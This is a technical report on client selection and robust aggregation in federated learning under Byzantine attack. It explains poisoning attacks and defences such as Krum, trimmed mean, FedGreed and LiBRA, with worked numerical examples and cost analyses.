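# Client selection in federated learning under Byzantine attack

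## What happens in a round of federated learning, and what can a Byzantine client do to it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave the clients that hold them. These clients may be phones, or organisations such as hospitals and banks. A central server holds the model. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the server only the resulting change to the model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method and its name. By 2019 Google was using it in its Gboard phone keyboard and Apple in the software that recognises "Hey Siri", according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

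The arrangement protects privacy, but it also removes most of the server's means of checking the clients' work. The server cannot see the data or the training, only the update each client sends back. A client may send a bad update because of a bug or because an attacker controls it. The server has to decide what to do with each update and whether to ask that client again. The second decision is part of client selection, in which the server chooses which clients will take part before each round.

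### One round, step by step

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds or thousands. Each round begins with selection. In a system of phones, the server samples from the devices that have checked in, and a phone checks in only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The server then broadcasts the model's current parameters, the numbers that define it, and each selected client downloads them with a program for training the model.

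The client then trains the model locally. It takes a small batch of its own examples, computes which way to move each parameter to reduce the model's error on them, takes a small step that way, and repeats with the next batch. After one or more passes through its data, it subtracts the old parameters from the new ones and uploads the difference, called its update. The server combines the clients' updates into one (aggregation), adds the result to the shared model, and starts the next round.

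*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes how rounds ran in Google's production system. The server picked a few hundred phones out of perhaps tens of thousands that checked in during a given window. It ignored phones that reported late, and abandoned the round if too few reported in time. Training a model with about 1.4 million parameters to predict the next word on the keyboard took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each, spread over five days and 1.5 million users.

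If the client sent its result after every step, training would take far more rounds. McMahan and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, which took 626 rounds with one step per client per round and 20 rounds with about 300 small steps. Clients therefore take many steps per round to reduce traffic, so each update arrives as the sum of hundreds of steps that only the client has seen.

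### Federated averaging

The standard aggregation rule, the formula by which the server combines a round's updates, is federated averaging. Wan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Shielding Federated Learning*, write it in terms of updates. With a small adjustment for rounds in which only some clients take part, it reads:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\, g_t^k, \qquad N_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k$$

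Here $w_t$ is the list of the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, and $w_{t+1}$ is the list at its end. $S_t$ is the set of clients whose updates the server combines in that round. Client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, and the clients in $S_t$ have $N_t$ in total. Client $k$'s update is $g_t^k = w_t^k - w_t$, where $w_t^k$ is the client's list of parameters after local training. Wan and colleagues, like McMahan and colleagues before them, write the sum over every client in the system. The weights here are adjusted to $n_k/N_t$ so that they still add up to one when some clients do not take part.

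Take three clients with 100 examples each, so that each has a weight of one third, and follow a single parameter. Honest training gives updates of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their average is 1.0, and the parameter rises by that much. Now let the client that would have sent 1.0 send −32 instead:

$$\frac{0.9 + 1.1 - 32}{3} = -10$$

The parameter moves ten times as far as it should, and in the wrong direction, even though two out of three clients did their work properly.

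An attacker can choose that −10 in advance. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that under any weighted average in which every client has some weight, a single client can force whatever result it likes. If the weights are $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, the other clients send $V_1, \dots, V_{n-1}$ and the attacker wants the result $U$, it sends

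$$V_n = \frac{U}{\lambda_n} - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n} V_i$$

and everything except $U$ cancels. In the example this is 3 × (−10) − (0.9 + 1.1) = −32. More honest clients do not help much. Among 100 equally weighted clients whose honest updates average 1.0, the attacker gets the same −10 by sending −1,099. Hitting an exact target does require knowledge of the other updates, which Blanchard and colleagues grant the attacker so as to cover the worst case. Wrecking the model requires only a large number.

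### Faults, poor data, poisoned data and manipulated updates

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through fault or malice. The term comes from distributed computing, where it describes a machine that fails in arbitrary ways instead of just stopping. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing defences, lists hardware and software failures, corrupted local data and malicious intent among the causes. An attacked client is a Byzantine client under an adversary's control. Within a single round, sending −32 does the same damage whether the cause is a fault or an adversary. The cause matters a good deal when deciding whether to select the client again, because a fault may be temporary, while an adversary will probably still be there in later rounds.

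Faults include network errors that distort an update in transit and bugs in the code that prepares the data. Avent and colleagues say such bugs can invert pixels or run words together, which the server cannot detect directly because it never sees the raw data. A client can also work correctly but have poor data, because its camera has a low resolution or its user mislabelled an example by accidentally tapping "not relevant". Avent and colleagues judge such non-malicious failures generally less damaging than attacks, but potentially more common.

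An adversary can corrupt a client's update in two ways. In data poisoning, the adversary alters the client's examples or their labels, and the client's software then trains faithfully on them. In update poisoning, also called model poisoning, the adversary writes the update directly and need not train at all. Because poisoned data also result in an altered update, Avent and colleagues treat data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning. They conjecture that it is provably weaker, though they knew of no formal statement of this. Data poisoning may still be easier to carry out on many clients at once, because the adversary needs access only to the data, not the software.

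Attacks also differ in aim. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model worse overall. In a targeted attack, or backdoor, the attacker tries to change the model's behaviour on a few inputs while leaving the rest intact, for instance by making it label green cars as birds.

### The attacks that experimenters use

Papers on defences rarely have real attackers to study. They simulate them, and mostly with the same few untargeted attacks.

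In the crudest attack, random noise, the client sends random numbers instead of its update. In sign flipping, it reverses the sign of every number in its update. If the client in the example whose honest update is 1.0 sends −1.0, the average falls from 1.0 to 0.33, and training continues in the right direction at a third of the speed. If it also triples the size and sends −3.0, the average becomes −0.33 and the parameter moves backwards. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, observe that random and reversed updates inevitably lie far from the honest ones, so a server with a suitable filter can find and discard them.

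Label flipping is a form of data poisoning in which the adversary swaps the labels of some examples, say by marking every 3 as an 8, or shuffles them at random. The resulting update still comes from real training, and it may resemble an honest one in size and in most of its parameters.

The most awkward of the standard attacks to defend against is "little is enough", also called the variance attack. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small, coordinated shifts within the normal spread of honest updates could defeat the defences of the time. In the three-client example, an attacker who sends 0.9 instead of 1.0 does not stand out as an outlier, because an honest client has sent the same value. The average drops only to 0.97. The harm comes from coordination, because honest clients' errors go in different directions and largely cancel, while attacked clients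 all shift their updates the same way, on many parameters at once, and can do so in every round.

A defence that handles one of these attacks may fail against another. González and colleagues give an example with ten honest clients, two Byzantine ones and very dissimilar data. An aggregation rule that drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter did well against an optimised version of the "little is enough" attack but poorly against two others. Their library therefore scores a defence by its worst result across all the attacks in a test.

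### IID and non-IID data

How unusual an update looks depends on how much the honest updates differ from one another, which depends on the clients' data. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, as if someone had shuffled one large dataset and dealt it out. They are non-IID when the distributions differ. Real clients' data are nearly always non-IID, because people take different photos and write different messages, and hospitals treat different patients.

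McMahan and colleagues built both cases from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. For the IID version, they shuffled the images and gave each of 100 clients 600 of them. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each client two blocks, so most clients had examples of only two digits. They call this deliberately harsh split "pathological". Other experimenters divide the data using random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, with a parameter that sets how much the clients' mixtures of labels differ.

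With non-IID data, honest updates can point in quite different directions. A client whose images show only 1s and 7s will send an update unlike any other client's, even though it is neither faulty nor malicious. González and colleagues warn that robust aggregation rules can wrongly treat such updates as outliers and discard them, which slows or spoils training.

### Why servers select only some clients

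Either all clients take part in every round (full participation) or a selected subset does (partial participation). Avent and colleagues describe two typical settings. When organisations train together, there are usually 2 to 100 clients, which are almost always available and can each join every round. When the clients are phones, there may be millions or even billions of them. The server selects 50 to 5,000 per round, and any one phone will probably take part only once in training a given model. An attacker who controls a single client is therefore a serious threat among organisations but may be insignificant among phones.

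Partial participation has nothing to do with attackers in the first place. It exists because additional clients bring less and less. McMahan and colleagues counted the rounds that a small network needed to reach 97% accuracy on the MNIST digits, with different numbers of their 100 clients in each round. Multiplying rounds by clients gives the number of updates that travelled to the server:

| Clients per round | Rounds, IID | Updates sent, IID | Rounds, non-IID | Updates sent, non-IID |
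|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 316 | 3,275 | 3,275 |
| 10 | 87 | 870 | 664 | 6,640 |
| 20 | 77 | 1,540 | 619 | 12,380 |
| 50 | 75 | 3,750 | 443 | 22,150 |
| 100 | 70 | 7,000 | 380 | 38,000 |

With IID data, going from 10 clients to all 100 saves 17 rounds but takes eight times the traffic. With non-IID data the extra clients help more, because they have digits the others lack, but the traffic still grows almost sixfold. Using one client per round takes the fewest uploads and by far the most rounds. McMahan and colleagues chose a tenth of the clients for most of their later experiments. Bonawitz and colleagues likewise found a few hundred phones per round sufficient for most models. They invited 130% of the number they wanted, to make up for the 6 to 10% that dropped out and to let the server ignore the slowest.

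The simplest way for the server to choose clients is at random. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) surveys the alternatives. Some servers skip clients that would take too long to train, or whose data are redundant or noisy. Others make sure to include clients with rare data, or give more weight to clients for which the model performs poorly, for fairness.

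### Three points at which a server can defend itself

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the ability to remain unaffected by threats or to recover from them. A server can work towards robustness before the round, at aggregation and after training.

The server chooses which clients to admit before the round starts. Google's system uses Android's attestation mechanism, which helps ensure that the device and the app are genuine. Bonawitz and colleagues say that this gives some protection against compromised phones, but they leave open what to do about people who feed bad data to uncompromised phones. A server can also select clients based on their past behaviour. Wan and colleagues treat this selection as a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options whose quality is revealed only by trying them.

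At aggregation, the server decides which updates to use and how to combine them. It may discard suspicious ones and average the rest, or replace the average with a rule that resists extreme values, such as the median or Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours. In the example with −32, the median is 0.9.

After training, Google tests the new model on live devices against the existing one, and developers commonly release a new model in stages so that they can withdraw it if it behaves badly. These checks catch a model that has plainly gone wrong, but they do not reveal which clients were responsible, and the rounds spent training it are still lost. A backdoor that leaves overall accuracy intact may well go undetected.

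The server can discard an update when it averages the updates, or exclude a client when it selects participants. Discarding leaves one update out of one average. By then the client has already downloaded the model, trained it and uploaded the result, and it remains as likely as before to be selected for the next round. Wan and colleagues criticise the defences they reviewed because the server keeps selecting clients it has already caught. An excluded client is not selected, for a time or for good, so it receives no model and sends no update. If the server wrongly discards an update, the model loses one honest contribution, but if it wrongly excludes a client, the model loses all of that client's data for as long as the exclusion lasts.

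To exclude a client, the server must also recognise it when it comes back. This is trivial among twenty hospitals, but in the phone systems that Avent and colleagues describe, the server has no client identifiers and the same phone will seldom take part twice.

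## How does a server filter bad updates within a single round?

A single-round filter compares the updates from that round with one another or tests them on the server's own data, without using what the same clients sent before. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) sorts the existing rules by what the server examines: the distances between updates, the statistics of each parameter, or the performance of the resulting model. Krum is the best-known rule based on distances, and several later filters reuse its score.

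### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues named Krum after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. The rule relies on honest updates lying close together. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the round's $n$ clients are Byzantine. For each update $V_i$ it computes the squared distance to every other update, which is the sum of the squared differences over all parameters. It then adds up the $n-f-2$ smallest of these distances:

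$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ is the set of the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $V_i$. The update with the lowest score wins. The server applies that one update to the model and discards all the others.

For example, with five clients and $f=1$, each score counts two neighbours. Four honest clients send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 for a single parameter, and an attacker sends −32.

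| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −32 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 1,082.41 + 1,089 = 2,171.41 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |

Krum picks 1.0, where a plain average would have given −5.54.

Leaving the most distant updates out of the score matters because two attackers can beat a rule that counts them all. Suppose seven clients take part, and five honest ones send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. One attacker sends −65, and the other sends −10, which is the average of all seven updates. The average of a set of points has the smallest sum of squared distances to them, so −10 scores 3,630, the best honest update scores 4,447, and the rule selects −10. Krum with $f=2$ counts only the three nearest neighbours, so −10 scores 356 and the honest updates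 score between 0.06 and 0.14.

Krum requires $n > 2f+2$, so ten clients can include at most three Byzantine ones. Each score uses $n-f-2$ neighbours. At most $f$ of them can be Byzantine, so at least $n-2f-2$ are honest. The condition makes that number at least one, so every score includes the distance to an honest update. An attacker therefore cannot get an update selected just by clustering all its updates far from the honest ones.

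An attacker can still get Krum to choose its update by placing it among the honest ones. Even so, Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's choice will point in roughly the right direction on average, provided the honest updates agree closely enough for the given $n$ and $f$. With ten clients and $f=2$, the typical distance between an honest update and the true gradient (the step computed from all the data together) must be less than a sixth of that gradient's length. Larger batches of examples bring the honest updates closer together, but the gradient shrinks as training succeeds, so the guarantee holds only until the model reaches a region where the error is nearly flat.

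The proof also assumes that honest updates come from one distribution and that each is a single gradient estimate, whereas clients in federated learning usually send the sum of many steps. Non-IID data can sharply reduce Krum's accuracy even when nobody attacks. In *FedGreed*, Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) trained models on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with ten clients and heavily skewed data (Dirichlet parameter 0.1). With no attacker, plain averaging reached 82% accuracy and Krum 21%. In every round, Krum replaced the shared model with that of a single client, whose data was spread very unevenly across the ten types of clothing.

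### Multi-Krum

Multi-Krum keeps $m$ updates and averages them, so it uses more of the honest clients' work than Krum does. Blanchard and colleagues first proposed selecting one update with Krum, removing it, scoring the rest again and repeating. Their proof for this version requires $n-m > 2f+2$, so the server can keep at most three of ten updates when $f=2$. In the conference version of the same paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) score the updates once and average the $m$ with the lowest scores. This takes less computation and allows a larger $m$. In the five-client example with $m=4$, this version gives 1.075, the exact average of the honest updates.

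Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the single sort is robust, but practitioners came to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum all the same. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) supplied a proof for a slightly altered score, which leaves out only the $f$ most distant updates where the original leaves out $f+1$. The alteration also raises the tolerable number of Byzantine clients from $f < (n-2)/2$ to $f < n/2$. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, use the same score and work out bounds on how far the result can go wrong. They measure a rule $F$ by its worst case over all possible updates $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and all possible sets $S$ of $n-f$ honest clients:

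$$\kappa^\star(F) = \sup \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average $\bar{x}_S$. The denominator is the variance of the honest updates, so a rule is allowed a larger error when those updates vary more. For 100 clients of which 10 are Byzantine, Krum's coefficient is between 1.2 and 6.6 and Multi-Krum's with $m=90$ is between 0.5 and 2.6, according to the bounds of Bareilles and colleagues. No rule can have a coefficient below 0.125. Because the ranges for Krum and Multi-Krum overlap, the bounds don't show whether Multi-Krum is better in the worst case, though it does better in most experiments.

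When no client attacks, averaging more updates recovers much of the accuracy lost to non-IID data. In the clothing experiment, Multi-Krum reached 82%, the same as plain averaging. Under attack, a low score is weak evidence that an update is honest if the honest updates are far apart. Kritharakis and colleagues had three of ten clients flip labels, which is within Krum's limit, and gave the server the correct $f$. Multi-Krum still did worse than plain averaging with no defence on all three of their datasets. On MNIST, it averaged 59% accuracy, compared with 84% for plain averaging.

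### Median and trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that work on each parameter separately instead of comparing whole updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the clients' values. The trimmed mean drops a fraction $\beta$ of the values from each end, then averages the rest. In the five-client example, the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean with $\beta = 0.2$ drops −32 and 1.3 and averages the other three values, which also gives 1.0.

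For a model with a million parameters, the server does this a million times, and the values it keeps may come from different clients each time. Neither rule therefore identifies which clients to exclude from the next round, even if the current round produces a decent model.

The median and the trimmed mean also differ in what the server must know about $f$. The median requires only that Byzantine clients stay in the minority, with some margin. For the trimmed mean, the server must choose a $\beta$ at least as large as the Byzantine fraction $f/n$, but too large a value discards honest information.

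Yin and colleagues also work out how much accuracy any defence must give up. If each of $n$ clients has $s$ examples from the same distribution, then for well-behaved (strongly convex) problems no method can guarantee an error in the parameters smaller than the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}}$$

The second term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as more clients join. The first is the error caused by Byzantine clients. It depends on their share of the federation, so adding clients doesn't reduce it if that share stays the same. More examples per client reduce it because honest updates then vary less, which limits how far an attacker can shift the result. The trimmed mean achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. The median has an extra error of order $1/s$, which matters when each client has few examples.

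In their experiment, 40 machines trained a simple classifier on MNIST, and two of them relabeled every digit $y$ as $9-y$. Accuracy with plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%. Using the median instead raised it to 87.2%, and using the trimmed mean raised it to 86.9%.

| Rule | Result on the five updates | What the server must know | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.0 | $f$ | $n > 2f+2$ |
| Multi-Krum, single sort, $m=4$ | 1.075 | $f$ and $m$ | $n > 2f+2$, or $n > 2f$ with the later score |
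| Median | 1.0 | nothing | Byzantine clients in the minority |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta=0.2$ | 1.0 | an upper bound on $f/n$ | $\beta < 1/2$ |

### Filters that use trusted data

All four rules need an honest majority, because the server has only the updates to go by. If attackers are as numerous as honest clients and agree more closely with one another, a rule based on distance will prefer them. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, observed this with IID data and five of ten clients flipping labels in the same way. Krum and Multi-Krum ended up at about 49% accuracy on MNIST, roughly half of what they reached without an attack. (Five out of ten is beyond Krum's limit, so this does not contradict the proof.)

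A server with some trustworthy labelled examples can test each client's model directly. FedGreed, the method of Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, works as follows in each round:

1. The server adds each update to the current model and measures the loss of the result, that is, its error on the trusted data.
2. It ranks the clients from lowest loss to highest and starts with the best one.
3. It averages in the next client's model. If the loss falls, it keeps the new average and tries the next client.
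4. At the first client that fails to lower the loss, it stops, and the average so far becomes the new shared model.

Suppose the trusted loss in the five-client example is the squared distance from 1.06. The server ranks the updates from lowest loss to highest as 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 1.3, −32. It starts with 1.1, which has a loss of 0.0016. Adding 1.0 gives an average of 1.05 and lowers the loss to 0.0001, so the server keeps both. Adding 0.9 would bring the average to 1.0 and raise the loss to 0.0036, so the server stops at 1.05. It therefore discards two honest updates, 0.9 and 1.3, along with −32. Discarding them does little harm to this round's model, but it would be a poor reason to exclude the clients that sent them.

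FedGreed needs no estimate of $f$. It needs a trustworthy server, suitable data and at least one honest client in each round. Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues explain why one honest client can be enough. Let $L$ be the true loss, $L_S$ the loss on the server's data, and $\delta$ the largest gap between the two for any model. If the server simply takes the model $w$ with the lowest trusted loss, then for any honest client's model $h$

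$$L(w) \le L_S(w) + \delta \le L_S(h) + \delta \le L(h) + 2\delta$$

Even if an attacker sent $w$, it is at most $2\delta$ worse than an honest client's model. FedGreed averages in further models only when they lower $L_S$, so the same bound holds for the averaged model. The bound is useful only when $\delta$ is small, which depends on how well the trusted data represent the clients' data.

In these experiments, the server had half of each dataset's test images, which is a generous amount. Ten clients trained for 50 rounds, and the attack began in the tenth round. With mildly skewed data and eight of the ten clients flipping labels, FedGreed still averaged 97% accuracy on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs. Without an attack, it reached 64% on CIFAR-10. The best of the other rules reached 32% on MNIST and 9% on CIFAR-10 under the same attack. The comparison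 with Krum means little here, because Krum's score includes no neighbours when $f=8$ and $n=10$.

FedGreed failed under a cruder attack when client data was heavily skewed. When three clients added random noise to their updates, its accuracy was 10% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, and 19% on Fashion-MNIST, where Multi-Krum's was 80%. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that a client with very skewed data may make hardly any progress on the server's more balanced examples, so a noisy model can score as well as an honest one.

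Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, set looser requirements for the server's data, which can differ from the clients' data. For a handwriting task they gave the server 900 characters in a cursive computer font, and for CIFAR-10 they gave it 900 photographs from another collection that contained no frogs, one of the ten classes. The server discards either the updates that point away from the direction its own data favour or a fixed fraction of updates with the worst loss on its data. It combines the rest with a geometric median (the point whose summed distance to all the updates is smallest) and then trains the model a little further on its own data. They found large gains in accuracy, in some cases with more than half of the clients malicious. However, discarding a fixed fraction again requires the server to guess the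 number of attackers.

### LiBRA: comparing outputs instead of parameters

Krum needs more computation as the model grows, because the server compares every pair of the $n$ clients on all $d$ model parameters, which takes on the order of $n^2d$ operations. LiBRA (Tijani, Jiang and Liu, *LIBRA*, presented October 2026) keeps Krum's score but applies it to much less data, comparing clients by what their models compute instead of by their parameters.

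After training, each client makes a "fingerprint" of its model. For each of the $C$ classes, it starts from ten images of random noise, the same ones for every client, and adjusts them over 1,000 steps to maximize its model's score for that class. It then records the model's scores for all $C$ classes on each adjusted image and averages them over the ten images for each class. This gives a table of $C \times C$ numbers, or 100 numbers for a ten-class task, however large the model. The client uploads this table with its ordinary update. The server computes Krum's score on the fingerprints and averages the updates of the clients with the best scores.

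The server's computation falls from order $n^2d$ to order $n^2C^2$, apart from a sorting term that both share. For the largest network tested, ResNet-9 (4.9 million parameters), the server compares 49,090 times fewer values per pair of clients.

Such drastic compression can work because Krum uses only the order of the scores. Tijani and colleagues prove that Krum selects no attacker if the fingerprints are sufficiently well separated. Suppose ten clients take part, two of them Byzantine, and no two honest fingerprints are farther apart than $\Delta$. An honest client's score, the sum of squared distances to its six nearest neighbours, is then at most $6\Delta^2$. A Byzantine client can have only one accomplice among its six, so if it is at least $(1+\gamma)\Delta$ from every honest client, it scores at least $5(1+\gamma)^2\Delta^2$. This is worse than any honest client's score whenever $\gamma$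 exceeds about 0.1. The same argument holds for distances between parameters. With non-IID data, honest clients may be as far from one another as from the attackers, which leaves no margin.

The tests used 100 clients, 25 of them adversarial. Most rules drew ten clients per round, always with exactly two adversaries among them. Tijani and colleagues tried four attacks on three combinations of dataset and model. Two were backdoors, in which one or nine altered pixels make the model assign an image to a class of the attacker's choice, and two swapped labels. They also tested Bulyan, a rule that selects updates by repeated Krum and then, for each parameter, averages the values closest to the median. Bulyan drew twelve clients per round. The one-pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9 gave these results, with an attack success of about 10% corresponding to chance:

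| Rule | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.8 | 99.9 |
| Median | 81.8 | 95.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.9 | 99.8 |
| Krum | 70.7 | 10.9 |
| Krum with fingerprints | 74.9 | 10.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 77.2 | 10.7 |
| Multi-Krum with fingerprints | 81.1 | 10.3 |
| Bulyan | 77.7 | 10.7 |
| Bulyan with fingerprints | 76.6 | 10.5 |

The attack worked against plain averaging in eleven of twelve settings, and in those eleven the fingerprint versions kept its success rate at or below 17.4%. The median and the trimmed mean stopped neither backdoor in any setting, even though the trimmed mean dropped eight of the ten values for each parameter. Fingerprints also raised clean accuracy by about four percentage points for Krum and Multi-Krum, but made almost no difference for Bulyan. When Tijani and colleagues ranked the same clients by both methods under the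 nine-pixel backdoor, the fingerprint separated attackers from honest clients about as well as the full set of parameters did.

The savings in running time are much smaller. Selection with ten clients ran only 1.9 to 8.2 times faster, because fixed overheads take up most of the time at that scale. For ResNet-9, the server saved about 0.2 seconds per round, while each client took an extra 18.8 seconds to make its fingerprint. Across the three models, making fingerprints took between 78% and 217% of the local training time. The number of values compared should affect running time more with many clients and very large models, but Tijani and colleagues did not test that case.

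Tijani and colleagues tested only IID data and no attacker that adapts to the defence. The lack of an adaptive attacker is the more serious gap, because each client computes its own fingerprint, so a Byzantine client can send an honest fingerprint with a poisoned update. The server could recompute the fingerprints from the uploaded models, but it would then have to do the extra computation for every client. Even an attacker that reports its fingerprint truthfully has many ways to alter its model, because 100 numbers cannot determine 4.9 million parameters. Tijani and colleagues calculate that, to a first approximation, more than four million independent directions of change leave the fingerprint the same.

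### Selection before and after training

LiBRA (Tijani and colleagues) and FedGreed (Kritharakis and colleagues) choose among updates that have already arrived. Both are called "client selection" in their papers, but this report uses that term for deciding which clients train at all. Filtering updates can protect the model, but it doesn't reduce the clients' computation or traffic. LiBRA increases both, although its fingerprint is only 400 bytes.

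None of these filters affects which clients the server selects for later rounds. The LiBRA tests ran for 100 rounds with two adversaries in each, so the server selected adversaries 200 times, or eight times each on average. Each time, the adversary received the model and sent back an update, which the server checked without considering that client's earlier updates. An attacker can exploit this by keeping its updates within the normal spread of honest ones, because they may not look suspicious in any single round.

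## What does it cost to let attacked clients keep taking part?

Suppose a server's filter catches every bad update. Attacked clients still cost something, because they take up places in the round.

The effect of letting attacked clients keep taking part depends on what the operator measures: the rounds needed to reach a target accuracy, the traffic, the computation by clients or the server, or the accuracy of the finished model. A change can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, when McMahan and colleagues selected more clients, they needed somewhat fewer rounds but multiplied the traffic. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) plots the same training runs against both rounds and the total number of examples the clients processed, because a run that looks fast on one scale can look wasteful on the other.

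### Fifty clients, fifteen of them malicious

Wan and colleagues ran a small experiment that isolates the cost of wasted places. They had 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, and the server selected ten per round. They trained the model in three ways:

- Random selection without a filter: the server averages all ten updates.
- Random selection with a perfect filter: the server discards every malicious update and averages the rest.
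- Honest-only selection: the server picks ten honest clients and averages all their updates.

With the perfect filter, training converged more slowly than when only honest clients were selected, and the final model was about 5% less accurate. No malicious update entered the model in either case, so the difference comes entirely from attackers taking places that honest clients could have filled.

Wan and colleagues call this a toy example and do not state the dataset, the attack or the number of rounds. The attack does not affect this comparison, but the dataset and the number of rounds could change the gap a lot.

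Honest-only selection also assumes that the server knows from the first round which clients are malicious. A real server has to let clients take part for a while before it can identify the attackers, and it will sometimes exclude an honest client by mistake. The 5% is therefore an upper bound on what a server with a perfect filter could gain by excluding attackers in this experiment. A server with a weaker filter might gain more, because excluding an attacker also keeps out the malicious updates that the filter would have missed.

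### Seven usable updates instead of ten

Since 30% of the clients are malicious, an average of seven of the ten places yield a usable update. Each honest update differs somewhat from the average over all honest clients. If these errors are independent and have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ updates has variance $\sigma^2/m$. The perfect filter therefore leaves the server with a noisier average than honest-only selection does:

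$$\frac{\sigma^2/7}{\sigma^2/10} = \frac{10}{7} \approx 1.43$$

The variance is about 43% higher, which makes the typical error about 20% larger. The number of honest clients also varies from round to round, and having only five raises the variance more than having nine lowers it, so the average increase in variance over all possible draws is about 49%.

The gap can be wider still with strongly non-IID data. If the updates differ mainly because the clients' data differ, the noise comes from leaving honest clients out of the round. By the usual formula for sampling without replacement, the variance is then 60% higher when the round includes seven of the 35 honest clients rather than ten.

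Noise slows training because each step points less reliably in the right direction. It can also lower the final accuracy. The slower run has made less progress if both stop after the same number of rounds, and if the step size stays fixed, noise keeps the model moving around the best solution instead of letting it settle there. All 35 honest clients contribute in both cases, so missing data do not explain the gap, but each contributes less often with random selection, in 20% of rounds instead of 29%.

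How much three more updates help depends on how many the server already has. Charles, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning*, varied the number of clients per round on four datasets, without attackers. Going from one client to a moderate number sped up training almost in proportion. Beyond a threshold, usually between 10 and 50 clients, adding more made little or no difference. The threshold was similar for federations of 500 and 342,477 clients, so the benefit depends on the number of updates, not the share of clients selected. A server with ten places per round is at the lower end of that range, where excluding attacked clients can still help. A server that selects 100 clients and discards 30 still has 70 honest updates, and another 30 would make little difference.

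The round counts reported by McMahan and colleagues give a rough estimate of the extra rounds needed. If the number of rounds on IID data follows a power law between one and ten clients, seven updates require about 22% more rounds than ten. The much flatter slope between ten and twenty clients would give about 7%. The same calculations for their non-IID data give 28% and 4%. In all four cases, the number of rounds increases by a smaller percentage than the variance, which increases by 43%.

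### Fixed places, over-selection and full participation

In Wan and colleagues' experiment, the server selected a fixed number of clients, so each attacker it selected took an honest client's place. A server can avoid this by selecting extra clients, as Google's system does to allow for dropouts. If 70% of clients are honest, the server needs to invite $10/0.7 \approx 14.3$ clients to get ten honest updates on average, which increases traffic by about 43%. With full participation, every honest client already takes part, so the server has no one left to invite.

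For 50 clients of which 15 are malicious, exclusion changes the average round as follows:

| Selection | Clients before exclusion | Honest updates before | Clients after exclusion | Honest updates after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten fixed places | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Over-selection for ten honest updates | 14.3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Full participation | 50 | 35 | 35 | 35 |

If the server selects a fixed number of clients each round, excluding attacked clients gives it more honest updates for the same traffic, while if it over-selects, exclusion gives it the same number of updates for less traffic. With full participation and a perfect filter, the server averages the same 35 updates with or without exclusion, so it gets the same model after the same number of rounds and exclusion saves only traffic and computation.

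The traffic saved under full participation is easy to work out. Let $n$ clients train for $T$ rounds, let a fraction $b$ of them be bad, and let the server exclude all the bad ones after round $\tau$. Count one unit of traffic each time a client downloads the model and uploads an update. Without exclusion, the total is $nT$. Exclusion removes $bn$ clients from the remaining $T-\tau$ rounds, so the fraction saved is

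$$\frac{bn(T-\tau)}{nT} = b\left(1-\frac{\tau}{T}\right)$$

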